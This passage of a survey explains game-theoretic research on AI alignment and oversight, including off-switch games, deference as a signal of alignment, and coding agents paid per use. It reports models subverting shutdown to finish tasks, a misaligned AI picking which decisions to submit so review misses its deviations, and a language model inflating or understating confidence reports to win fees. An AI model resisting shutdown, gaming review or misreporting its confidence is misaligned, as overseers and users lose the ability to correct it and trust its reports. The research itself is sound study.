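The paper's main theorem extends this to any number of groups. When α is low, the designer reveals enough in every group for an aligned AI to identify everyone who needs treatment. As α rises, the designer switches to a rarer attribute in groups where p is between 1/3 and 2/3, starting with those where p is farthest from 1/2. Once α passes 1/2, the designer reveals nothing in any group. In a group where 65% need treatment, the designer switches to the rarer attribute when α is about 0.13, and the AI can then affect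 the treatment of at most 30% of the group. Where 52% need treatment, the designer switches at about 0.48, and the AI can then affect the treatment of only 4%.

A cautious designer should reveal to the AI attributes that single out small segments of the population. The designer doesn't know how an attribute relates to the need for treatment, so it can't check whether the AI is using the attribute properly. But it does know how many patients have the attribute, and that number limits the harm the AI can do by lying.

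Fudenberg and Liang suggest that the weight α could be the probability that the AI is misaligned, but their best case also requires the attribute to be as useful as possible. Suppose that p is 0.3 and the attribute marks 30% of patients but is unrelated to the need for treatment. An aligned AI can't use it to help, but a misaligned AI can claim that every marked patient needs treatment. The designer would then treat a random 30% of patients and lose 0.12. A designer who is 80% sure that the AI is aligned could therefore still lose by revealing the attribute.

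The designer also takes every consistent report at face value. When p is 0.4, the misaligned AI recommends treating 60% of patients, while an aligned AI recommends treating 40% in the best case. A receiver in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium might suspect misalignment on seeing the higher number. Fudenberg and Liang's designer can't draw this inference because it assigns no probabilities to the ways the attribute could relate to need, so it can't tell which report an aligned AI would be more likely to make.

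### Attributes that can prove need but can't rule it out

The revised *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) lets the designer fix the share of patients treated in each group, while the AI chooses which patients they are. When p is 0.4 and exactly 40% are treated, the worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4. But if the AI's information is otherwise unrestricted, changing the treatment rate only moves the best and worst cases by equal amounts in opposite directions, and a designer with α above 1/2 still does best to exclude the AI.

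The designer can do better by also limiting how informative the attributes are. Suppose that 4/9 of patients need treatment and α is 5/8. With unrestricted information and a treatment rate of 4/9, the designer's weighted payoff is −1/9. Suppose instead that the designer picks attributes that could show that a patient certainly needs treatment but could never put the chance below 1/3, and treats 1/6 of patients. At best, all of the treated patients need treatment, which gives 1/6. At worst, only a third of them do, which gives 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18. The weighted payoff is now

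5/8 × (−1/18) + 3/8 × 1/6 = 1/36,

which is better than the 0 from shutting the AI out.

The asymmetry helps because an aligned AI looks for patients who clearly need treatment, while a misaligned AI looks for those who clearly don't. Attributes that can prove need but can't rule it out are therefore more useful to the aligned AI. It still misses some patients it could have found with unrestricted information, which would have let it identify everyone who needs treatment (4/9 of all patients). In groups where most patients need treatment, the asymmetry reverses, and the designer should reveal attributes that can identify the patients who don't.

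With these controls, the designer relies on the AI longest in groups where p is close to 1/2. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with three age groups, in which treatment would help 1/10, 7/10 and 4/9 of patients. As α, the weight on the worst case, rises, the designer stops relying on the AI at about 0.56 for the first group, 0.71 for the second and 0.90 for the third.

This requires the designer to know the limits on how informative an attribute is without knowing how it relates to need. In the example, the loss of 1/18 is the worst case only if the lower limit of 1/3 is correct. If a hospital withholds an attribute, the AI might also be able to infer it from free-text notes. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how a designer could derive such limits from the statistical properties of real data.

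Their AI is also either a perfect ally or a perfect enemy, and they leave partial alignment for future work. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that trusting an AI with whatever problem comes up requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating a specific kind of problem can be worthwhile despite significant misalignment, because the AI may be more accurate or have better options.

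### What people believe about an AI's choices

These models assume that the receiver takes the possibility of misalignment seriously and weighs it sensibly. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested a related belief, namely how far people expect an AI's choices to resemble their own. In January 2025, they recruited 300 people in the United States online through Prolific. Participants first made nine decisions for small amounts of money, such as how much to bet or give away. They then predicted the average choice that an AI chatbot had made for a human user in the same nine problems and one new one. A prediction within 10% earned them 10 cents. Participants did not know that the chatbot was GPT-4o.

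| Problem | People's own average | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Bet from 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times the bet | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 |
| Give to a stranger from 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's own average choice than to GPT-4o's. He and colleagues measured this with a score that is 0 if the prediction matches the human average and 1 if it matches the AI's. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The measure is somewhat generous because it ignores the direction of the error. In the first problem in the table, people expected the AI to bet more than they did, but it bet much less, and the score was still 0.15.

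Individuals also expected the AI to share their tastes. Someone who bet 10 tokens more than average in the first problem typically predicted that the AI would bet almost 4 more. Across the nine problems, each extra unit in a person's own choice raised their prediction by 0.15 to 0.49 units. Participants' generosity in the other problems also predicted how much they expected the AI to give away in the new one, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. He and colleagues found no evidence that people who used AI more often made this mistake less.

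In a September 2025 follow-up, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead. They projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate, probably because people resemble each other more than they resemble GPT-4o.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about the beliefs in Fudenberg and Liang's model. GPT-4o was not trying to harm anyone, and the problems concerned tastes, so they had no correct answers that an adviser could misreport. The prompts also made it answer immediately, without reasoning, and newer systems may choose differently. A hospital could test an AI before using it, but the participants could not. People's tendency to project their own tastes onto the AI is more likely to carry over to newer systems, because it doesn't depend on what the AI chooses. This tendency suggests that people who rely on intuition will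 put too little weight on the possibility that an adviser's goals differ from theirs.

He and colleagues show in a simple model that when users underestimate an AI's bias, a better-aligned AI can do more harm. Suppose that a user loses 1 on average if she acts without studying a decision. If she delegates to the AI, she loses the square of its bias, but she perceives only half of that bias. When the bias is 2.1, she expects to lose 1.05² = 1.10 by delegating, so she doesn't delegate. If developers reduce the bias to 1.9, she expects to lose only 0.95² = 0.90. She now delegates whenever she would lose more than 0.90 by studying the decision herself, and her actual loss is 1.9² = 3.61. In the experiment, He and colleagues estimated that participants perceived only 8% to 20% of the AI's bias.

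## AI systems that ask for oversight or defer to a human

Even if an AI gives no advice, a person may be able to infer what it has found, or what its goals are, from its choice to stop and let her decide.

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the *off-switch game*, in which an AI considers taking some action for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for her to approve the action or switch it off. Both receive the same payoff, but only the person knows her preferences. Suppose that, as far as the AI knows, the action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 to her. Acting yields 1 on average and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields 1.5 on average, because she will approve the action only if it is worth 3. The AI therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone if the person is rational, waiting for her decision doesn't lower the payoff, and she knows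 everything relevant that the AI knows.

### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the last of these conditions. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

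| Person's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. Her best rule is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The AI does better to run legacy code without asking and wait only when the code is modern, so that waiting signals modern code. The person's rule stays the same, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

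The AI and the person share one payoff, so Garber and colleagues can solve the game by finding the pair of policies that maximises it. That pair is an equilibrium in which neither side has a reason to lie, because neither can gain by changing its policy when the shared payoff is already as high as possible. Randomising can't improve on the pair, since a random policy only averages the payoffs of fixed ones.

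The best pair may not be the only equilibrium. Suppose the AI waits when the code is legacy and switches itself off when it is modern, while the person approves on version 1.0 and refuses on version 2.0. Neither can gain by changing policy alone, but the average payoff is only 0.75. Waiting here means that the code is legacy, the opposite of what it means in the best pair. The method assumes that the two sides have somehow settled on the better convention.

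### How a second message can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues also let the two sides exchange cheap-talk messages before acting. The two sides have no conflict of interest, so only the number of available messages limits what they can communicate. In the file example, two messages are enough for the AI to name the type of code. It can then always wait, and the average payoff rises to 2. An AI that can report everything it has observed can always defer in this way, but having too few messages to do so can make it defer less.

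Suppose the AI can make one of three findings. Two are rare, each with probability p, and the third is common. The person sees one of four equally likely situations. The table below lists each payoff multiplied by the probability of the finding, so the average payoff is the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead, divided by four.

| Person's situation | Rare finding 1 | Rare finding 2 | Common finding |
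|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

- **No communication.** The AI always waits, and the person approves only in situation 4. The average is 30/4 = 7.5.
- **Two messages.** The AI waits on the rare findings and uses a different message for each. The person approves rare finding 1 in situations 1 and 4, and rare finding 2 in situations 2 and 4. On the common finding, the AI acts without asking. The average is (15 + 15 + 9.5)/4 = 9.875.
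- **Three messages.** The AI reports every finding and always waits again. The average is 41.5/4 = 10.375.

If the AI always waited with only two messages, the common finding would have to share a message with a rare one, and the average could not exceed 9.75. By acting alone on the common finding, the AI can use a separate message for each rare finding, where the person's knowledge matters most. If each rare finding has a probability of 1%, adding the second message means the AI waits 2% of the time instead of always.

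This table uses 1.5 where Garber and colleagues' example has 1. With 1, the result is 9.75 whether the AI always waits or acts alone on the common finding, so their example doesn't quite prove their claim that the AI must defer less. Using 1.5 breaks the tie.

Giving the person better information can have the same effect. In a variant of the file game with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always waits if the person can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the whole number, the AI runs one of the two kinds of code without asking.

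More information or more messages never lower the payoff from the best pair of strategies, because the two sides could ignore them. This guarantee fails if the person infers nothing from the AI's decision to wait. In one example, giving such a person more information reduces the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, so even an AI that shares her goals would prefer to keep her less informed.

In these games, an AI that bypasses the person is doing the right thing as judged by the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues worry about such bypassing because a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about. They leave open how often cases like their examples occur in practice.

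### Deference as evidence of alignment

A model in which the human and the AI share a payoff rules out misalignment by assumption. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest that deference might help detect misalignment. A less aligned AI loses more, by its own standards, when a person replaces its preferred action with her own. Willingness to seek human input could therefore be a costly signal of alignment, as education is a signal of ability in Spence's model.

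Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions. A person who reviewed all of them would overrule an aligned AI on 2 and a misaligned AI on 20. Each reversal lowers the AI's payoff by 0.5, and being trusted afterwards raises it by 1. If the person reviews 20 decisions chosen at random, the expected loss from reversals is 0.2 for the aligned AI and 2 for the misaligned AI, so only the aligned AI gains by agreeing to the review.

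If the AI chooses which 20 decisions to submit, the signal fails. The misaligned AI can pick them from the 80 on which it agrees with the person, lose nothing, and act as it likes on the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also raise the objection that a system could exploit a test based only on how often it asks. They think a test might work if it also considered which actions the AI asks about, but they don't design one. Random selection works in the example partly because the later stakes are small. If trust were worth 3, the misaligned AI would accept the review too, just as a hostile oracle gives good advice when it has enough to gain from being trusted later.

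If an AI rarely asks, that isn't good evidence of misalignment either. In the file game, an AI that fully shares the person's payoff runs the code without asking half the time, because it has information she lacks.

Deference in actual language models can also depend on where an instruction appears. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned models of a coming shutdown while they still had tasks to complete. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism in order to finish. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's prompt. A deference rate measured with the instruction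 in only one place is therefore weak evidence about a model's goals.

### An AI that pays to ask

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a game in which asking carries a penalty and the AI and the human each have private information. A contextual bandit is a repeated decision problem in which an action doesn't affect which situations come up later. In each round, the AI either *plays*, carrying out its proposal, or *asks*. At the same time, the human chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. Her choice takes effect only if the AI asks, and overseeing then lets her stop the action.

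Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot can tell whether the shelf bracket is about to give way, but the operator can't, and she puts the chance at 30%. Retrieval is worth 430 to her on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't, while stopping is worth 0. The robot doesn't know how much she minds damage. It thinks there is a 50% chance that she has these payoffs, and a 50% chance that she would want the retrieval to go ahead whether or not the bracket is sound. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and overseeing carries none.

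Each side's choice can reveal what it knows. If the robot asks only when the bracket is failing, a request reveals the danger to the operator. If she then stops the retrieval, the robot learns that she minds damage. If the robot plays instead of asking, it doesn't see whether she would have overseen it, so it learns nothing about her values from her choice.

Tong solves a single round in two ways. One is the *team optimum*, in which a coordinator picks both sides' rules to maximise their shared payoff. The robot asks only when the bracket is failing, and an operator who minds damage then stops it. Asking then reduces the payoff by 100 but avoids an average loss of 0.5 × 840 = 420. It is worthwhile whenever the chance that the operator minds damage exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. The operator's own estimate of the danger doesn't affect this threshold, because she can infer from the request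 that the bracket is failing.

The other solution is a *myopic* rule, under which the operator doesn't treat a request as evidence. She still puts the danger at 30%, so she values the retrieval at

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49,

and lets it go ahead. The robot knows that asking would cost 100 and change nothing, so it plays and the stack is likely to fall. She would oversee only if she thought the danger was above 430/1270, or about 34%. Below that level, the robot knows about a hazard that the operator would want to stop, but has no useful way to tell her.

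Tong doesn't define a perfect Bayesian equilibrium for the game. The team optimum is one, for the same reason as in Garber and colleagues' game. The myopic outcome can be one too. If the robot never asks, a request would be unexpected, so the operator may still put the probability of danger at 30% after one. That belief is implausible because a robot that has found a sound bracket can only lose by asking, so a request should make her suspect a hazard. A refinement that required her to reason this way would rule out the myopic outcome. In practice, an interface could explain what a request means.

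Over repeated rounds, a myopic operator can learn from accidents or from requests. Tong assumes that a request changes the operator's beliefs only from the next round on, so the first hazardous retrieval still goes ahead. Asking whenever there is a hazard then beats always playing if the chance that the operator minds damage is above the one-round threshold divided by the discount factor (the weight of the next round relative to this one). With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold rises from about 12% to 13%.

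Tong doesn't compare asking for oversight with letting the operator learn from outcomes. In the warehouse example, the first request has no advantage over learning from outcomes. Even the mildest outcome of a failing bracket, a normal pick followed by later instability, raises the operator's estimate from 30% to 46%, which is enough for her to oversee in the next round. An early request would be more useful where harm takes longer to show.

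### When the human sends the message

In the off-switch game of Benavoli and colleagues, a person tells the machine which options she prefers, such as a risotto with more butter over one with less. The machine estimates her preferences from these comparisons, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to her.

Benavoli and colleagues show that a human supervisor has no incentive to lie when she compares options for a machine. This makes sense because the machine aims to satisfy her preferences, and false comparisons would mislead it about them. She can still make mistakes, since people find it hard to rank options they like almost equally. If she does, the machine will remain under her supervision only if it accounts for its own uncertainty about her preferences. If it treated its best guess as certain, it would have no reason to consult someone who is sometimes wrong.

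They also find that the best strategy changes when messages are costly. For example, a person who finds comparisons tiresome might make fewer of them, leaving the machine less certain about what she wants. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues add that forcing her to choose between options she can't compare makes her look irrational. She may choose differently each time, and the machine can wrongly treat this as error.

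### When a helpful AI can't credibly stay silent

An AI that shares a person's goals and tells only the truth can still harm her if other people react to what it might disclose. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example with a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker doesn't know which she is and chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. Each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's:

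| Defender | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without an AI, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it chooses the minor attack. The defender then gets 2.

The defender does worse on average with an AI that knows her strength, can prove it publicly, and always does what is best for her once it knows. If she is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away, and she gets 3. But the attacker then knows that silence means she is weak and responds with a major attack, which leaves her with −10. Her average is (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5, compared with 2 without the AI. This is the unravelling argument applied to evidence that the defender would rather nobody had. If the AI could commit in advance to staying silent, she would get 2 again. Without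 that commitment, the attacker won't believe that the AI would stay silent about a strong defender.

Private advice can cause similar harm. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, a defender without an AI declines to guess a hidden fact, and the attacker's best response leaves her with a payoff of 3. If an AI can tell her the fact privately, guessing correctly gives her 1 more than declining, whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects her to guess correctly and changes its move, which reduces her payoff to 2.

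Both results require the attacker to know that the AI is informed. Suppose that in the first game the AI knows the defender's strength only 60% of the time, and the attacker can't tell when. A silent AI might then simply not know her strength, so the attacker puts the chance that she is strong at 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, and still prefers a minor attack to a major one. The defender gets 3 when the AI proves her strength, which happens 30% of the time, and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2.3. She is better off with this AI than with none, and much better off than with one that always knows her strength.

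## Confidence reports when the AI is paid for being used

An AI that lets a person decide gives up little if it shares her goals. But if it earns a fee each time she uses it, it can lose that fee by admitting that it will probably fail. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this conflict. In the paper's example, a software engineer has a series of features to build. For each one, a coding agent reports how confident it is, and she either pays it to build the feature or builds it herself. The reports are cheap talk, so only the prospect of future fees could restrain an agent that wants her to delegate everything.

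### When a confident report is worth following

A completed task is worth r to the user. If she does it herself, she always succeeds but spends effort worth e, which leaves r − e. If she delegates, she pays a fee c, which is less than e, and the agent succeeds with probability p, so she gets rp − c on average. Delegating is better when

rp − c > r − e, that is, when p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

With r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

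The agent gets the fee whether or not it succeeds. Before reporting, it learns whether the task is easy for it (a 0.9 chance of success) or hard (a 0.3 chance). Delegating is worth 8 to the user on an easy task and 2 on a hard one, and doing the task herself is worth 6. If she knew which tasks were easy, she would delegate only those.

The agent can report only high or low confidence. Its type has two parts, honesty and ability, and the user sees neither. An *honest* agent always reports truthfully, while a *strategic* one reports whatever earns the most fees. An *able* agent finds more tasks easy than a less able one. Suppose able agents find 80% of tasks easy, less able agents find 20% easy, and the two are equally common. Average ability, meaning the overall share of easy tasks, is then 0.5.

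Suppose also that strategic agents report high confidence on everything. If a share h of agents are honest, high reports come from all the easy tasks, which make up 0.5 of the total, and from the hard tasks of strategic agents, which make up 0.5(1 − h). The odds that a high report refers to an easy task are therefore

0.5 / (0.5(1 − h)) = 1/(1 − h).

Arghal and colleagues call these odds the *trust index*. With average ability A, and honesty unrelated to ability, the general formula is A/((1 − h)(1 − A)). The user should follow a high report if the index is at least

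(0.7 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.7) = 2,

because a task that is easy with probability 2/3 has a 0.7 chance of success. With average ability at 0.5, she follows high reports only if at least half of agents are honest. If 80% are honest, she gains 0.6 per task compared with doing everything herself, and she would gain 1 if all reports were true. If fewer than half are honest, she does everything herself, even though half of the tasks would be worth delegating.

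### A reputation for honesty and ability

The game has two rounds, and the user faces the same agent with a new task in each. She learns whether the agent can do a task only if she delegates it. An agent can therefore avoid a test by sending a report that leads her to do the task herself.

Arghal and colleagues look for a *Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium* (MPBE), a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which each side's strategy depends on the past only through a summary called the *state*. Here the state is the agent's reputation, meaning the user's current beliefs about the agent's type. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, use the same idea for games that never end, where a shared public belief replaces the growing history.

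The state has to record a probability for each combination of honesty and ability, because separate figures for the two would lose the link between them. Suppose that 80% of agents are honest, strategic agents always report high confidence, and a delegated task fails. The user's belief that the agent is honest then falls to 33%. The chance that the agent is able is 80% if it is honest, since it then had an easy task and bad luck, but only about 28% if it is strategic.

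What the user learns from a failure also depends on how often they expect strategic agents to bluff. *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (2015) points out that some earlier methods made beliefs independent of players' past strategies, which rules out signalling. MPBE lets beliefs depend on those strategies, but it excludes equilibria in which the user treats two agents with the same reputation differently because of how they acquired it. In *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) considers this kind of restriction fine for a descriptive model but problematic as a reason to choose one equilibrium over another.

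### Why strategic agents don't report honestly

In the last round, a strategic agent has no future fees to lose, so it reports high confidence whenever that helps it get hired. Its best report in the first round is less obvious, because a failure could cost it the next fee.

If the user expected even strategic agents to be truthful, she would take a high report to mean an easy task and attribute any failure to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report high, collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation for honesty. The high report would also make it look more able, raising her estimate of its share of easy tasks from 0.5 to 0.68, while a truthful low report would lower the estimate to 0.32. Truthful reporting therefore can't be an equilibrium, because a user who expects it has no way to penalise lying.

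The proof by Arghal and colleagues excludes any last-round equilibrium if another would leave both sides strictly better off. This rules out equilibria in which the user refuses a well-regarded agent whatever it reports. Without this assumption, they find a case in which truthful reporting survives. An agent that reports high confidence earns the first fee and is then refused, while one that reports low confidence misses the first fee but earns an equally valuable second one. The agent has no reason to lie in this case, but only because its total pay is the same either way.

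### How much a strategic agent inflates

Let κ be the value to the agent of a fee now, relative to a fee in the next round. Consider a strategic agent with a hard task, facing a user who follows high reports and rejects low ones. If she expects strategic agents to report high on everything, a low report must come from an honest agent. It earns nothing now but secures the next fee, which is worth 1 on this scale. A bluff earns κ now, and its effect on the next fee depends on how strong the agent's reputation is:

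| User's trust after a high report | Value of a bluff | Strategic agents always bluff if | Share of honest agents in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives even a failure | κ + 1 | κ has any value | above 91% |
| Survives a success but not a failure | κ + 0.3 | κ > 0.7 | 50% to 91% |
| Disappears even after a success | κ | κ > 1 | does not occur |

When the condition in the third column holds, the only equilibrium with this kind of user is one where the strategic agent inflates every report, except possibly at borderline parameter values. In the first row, the user is so sure of the agent's honesty that she still blames a failure mostly on bad luck, so even a very patient strategic agent inflates every report.

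In the second row, agents with κ below 0.7 bluff on some hard tasks. They don't always bluff, because a low report would then earn more, and they don't always tell the truth, because bluffing would then go unpunished. With 80% of agents honest, strategic agents bluff on about 38% of hard tasks, the rate at which one failure leaves the user indifferent about hiring again. If κ is 0.35, she forgives a failure half the time, so bluffing is worth 0.35 + 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1, the same as a low report. Making the agent more patient makes the user more forgiving but doesn't reduce bluffing.

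Greater trust can mean more bluffing. If 90% of agents are honest, strategic agents bluff on about 85% of hard tasks. The pattern reverses at lower levels of trust, and the rate is 54% when 60% are honest. A report of low confidence reveals that the task is hard, which makes the agent look less able, so the user hires it again only if the report is also good evidence of honesty. For that, strategic agents must bluff often enough that they make few of the low reports.

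### Understating confidence to avoid a test

An agent may even want to report low on an easy task. Suppose again that 80% of agents are honest and the user expects strategic agents to report high on everything. On an easy task, a high report is worth κ + 0.9, because the agent has a 10% chance of failing and losing her trust. A low report is worth 1, so an agent with κ below 0.1 would rather give up the current fee than take that risk.

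This doesn't last if the user follows high reports and rejects low ones. Failure is more likely on hard tasks, so strategic agents would report low on those too, and only honest agents would send high reports. The user would then forgive failures, and strategic agents would go back to reporting high.

Agents can understate their confidence in equilibrium if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents report high on easy tasks and low on hard ones, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber honest agents. In one of Arghal and colleagues' examples, 15% of agents are honest and 86% of tasks are easy. Strategic agents report low on every easy task and high on 30% of hard ones. As a result, 87.5% of low reports are for easy tasks, compared with 78% of high reports. The user rejects every high report and accepts five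 in six low ones. Strategic agents therefore understate their confidence on easy tasks to get hired, and claim high confidence on some hard tasks to avoid being tested on them. The model doesn't explain how users would come to treat confidence as a bad sign.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, as the agent. Each prompt gave the rules of the game, the user's beliefs about the agent, the weight on each round's fee and the true chance of success, which was 0.85 or 0.15. The user's threshold was 0.6. The researchers also told the model that it was strategic and able, and that a strategic agent's report "need not match its true probability". They paired each of 25 combinations of beliefs with each of four weights, and asked for 20 reports on each of the two kinds of task in every pairing, for a total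 of 4,000 queries. They calculated the user's response instead of recruiting people.

The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy tasks. This table compares its bluffing on hard tasks with the equilibrium. *Patient* covers the three lower weights on the current fee, and *impatient* covers the highest.

| User's trust after a high report | Model, patient | Equilibrium, patient | Model, impatient | Equilibrium, impatient |
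|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives even a failure | 59% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Survives only a success | 56% | 57% | 69% | 100% |
| Absent from the start | 45% | no prediction | 53% | no prediction |

The close match between 56% and 57% is misleading, because the equilibrium rate ranges from 14% to 93% across the individual combinations of beliefs behind these averages, while the model's rate stayed between 52% and 62%. The model also bluffed about half the time in the last row, where no report would get it hired in equilibrium. A general tendency to claim high confidence when told to be strategic would explain much of this. The rise in bluffing when the current fee matters more is better evidence that the model responded to the payoffs, although the theory predicts no rise in the first row.

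Arghal and colleagues attribute the model's restraint to pessimism about the user. In cases where she was certain to follow a high report, the model estimated the chance at 68% on average. Where its reputation was secure, it estimated that it would receive only 44% of the next fee. In 95% of cases without ties, it chose the report with the higher payoff by its own estimates. But it gave those estimates in the same response as the report, so they may partly be justifications for a choice it would have made anyway.

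The results also depended on the prompt's wording. The bluffing rate ranged from 56%, the headline figure, to 86% across the five versions that the researchers compared with the equilibrium. When the prompt asked only for a report, the model responded to the weight on the current fee but hardly to the user's trust in its honesty. When the prompt also asked what the user would do, this pattern reversed. The evidence that the model inflates its confidence reports is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any account of how it weighs its reputation.

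### Confidence in its own answers

Arghal and colleagues also gave the model multiple-choice mathematics questions, so that it had to judge its own chance of being right. They asked each question once plainly and once inside the game, where the model could report any confidence from 0 to 1. The results cover 1,088 pairs of responses to 478 different questions:

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
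|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence is 0.9 or more | 0.868 | 0.740 |

Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from a drop in accuracy that the researchers could not explain. The confidence reports also became less informative, which matters more to a user. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers halved, and a report of 0.9 or more became a much weaker sign of a correct answer.

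When the model's plain confidence was below 0.6, it reported at least 0.6 in the game 65% of the time. With the same style of prompt, it had bluffed on 62% of hard tasks when told its chances. Some of the 65% may be chance variation, because a model that gives an unusually low figure once will often give a higher one when asked again. The game prompt also described the model as strategic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fee. A version of the game with a guaranteed fee would help separate the effect of the fee from the effect of that description.

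### What inflated reports cost the user

Suppose that half of agents are honest and strategic agents bluff on 56% of hard tasks. With the numbers used earlier, truthful reports would gain the user 1 per task. Bluffs occur on 14% of all tasks, and she loses 4 on each one if she follows it, which reduces that gain by 0.56. Knowing the bluffing rate doesn't help her, because a high report still means a 77% chance of success. That is above her threshold, so her best response is to keep following it.

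If every agent were strategic, a user who took reports at face value would lose 1.12 per task, leaving her worse off than without an agent. A user who knew the bluffing rate would do every task herself and lose 0.12 less, giving up only the original gain of 1. She could not recover that gain because the reports would no longer be informative enough to act on.

Arghal and colleagues made the same calculation for the model's measured behaviour over two rounds. On average, a user who took reports at face value lost 68% of the gains from delegation. Lost information accounted for 71% of that loss, and the user could have avoided the rest by knowing how strategic agents report. The share due to lost information rose from 59% when the user put the chance of honesty at 10% to 95% when she put it at 90%.

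A larger share of able agents reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. If all agents are strategic, the trusting user's loss falls from 562% of the gains when none are able to 36% when all are, and she breaks even when 64% are able. When more than 73% are able, she does better than a user who knows the reporting rule but underestimates the agents' ability, because that user refuses too much useful work.

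The 68% is a projection from prompted behaviour. The researchers measured only first-round reports and assumed that strategic agents always report high in the second round, where 66% of the loss occurs. They also assumed that less able agents bluff as often as able ones, although their rate was 11 percentage points lower in a smaller test. With the prompt whose reports caused the largest loss, the estimate rises to 85%. The calculation holds the agent's pay fixed, so it doesn't show how much paying for accuracy could recover.

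### Longer relationships and real fees

The user in the model is short-sighted and never delegates a task just to learn about the agent. An engineer who planned ahead might try the agent on a few small tasks even after low confidence reports, which would make it harder for the agent to avoid being tested. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments would weaken this part of their model.

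They treat the second round as a stand-in for all later business, but two rounds give a reputation little time to collapse or recover. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a game in which a long-lived player's concern to look good destroys the whole value of the relationship. Its example is a mechanic whom customers can judge only after hiring him. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018) describes an "echo" in the same game, in which bad signals stop later customers from hiring, which leads to still less hiring. If customers remember only a short period, the collapse doesn't happen, but they also learn too little to change their decisions.

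The mechanic's problem need not carry over to a coding agent that earns a fee for each task. According to *When is Reputation Bad?*, reputation does this kind of harm when customers can stay away and every action that would attract them might also be taken as a sign of a bad type. An honest agent's high report could be such an action, since strategic agents send high reports too. Deb, Pai and Mitchell, in *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, study an agent that wants to keep being used whether or not it can produce anything of value, which is closer to a company selling AI services. They find that reputational incentives can be extremely strong unless both sides coordinate on very inefficient behaviour. Results from two rounds with a short-sighted user are therefore weak evidence of where a long relationship would settle.

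Limiting reports to high and low may matter less, at least for this language model. In the mathematics experiment, it could report any number between 0 and 1, but 56% of its reports in the game were exactly 1.

The incentive is harder to generalise from because it existed only in the prompt, as in the benchmark based on Crawford and Sobel's model. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human feedback could make a model seek engagement or revenue without anyone intending it. If users rate answers before discovering mistakes, training could reward inflated confidence every time. If they stop using a model after it fails, and training takes this into account, reputation could restrain the model as the theory describes.

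## Approval rules based on scored reports

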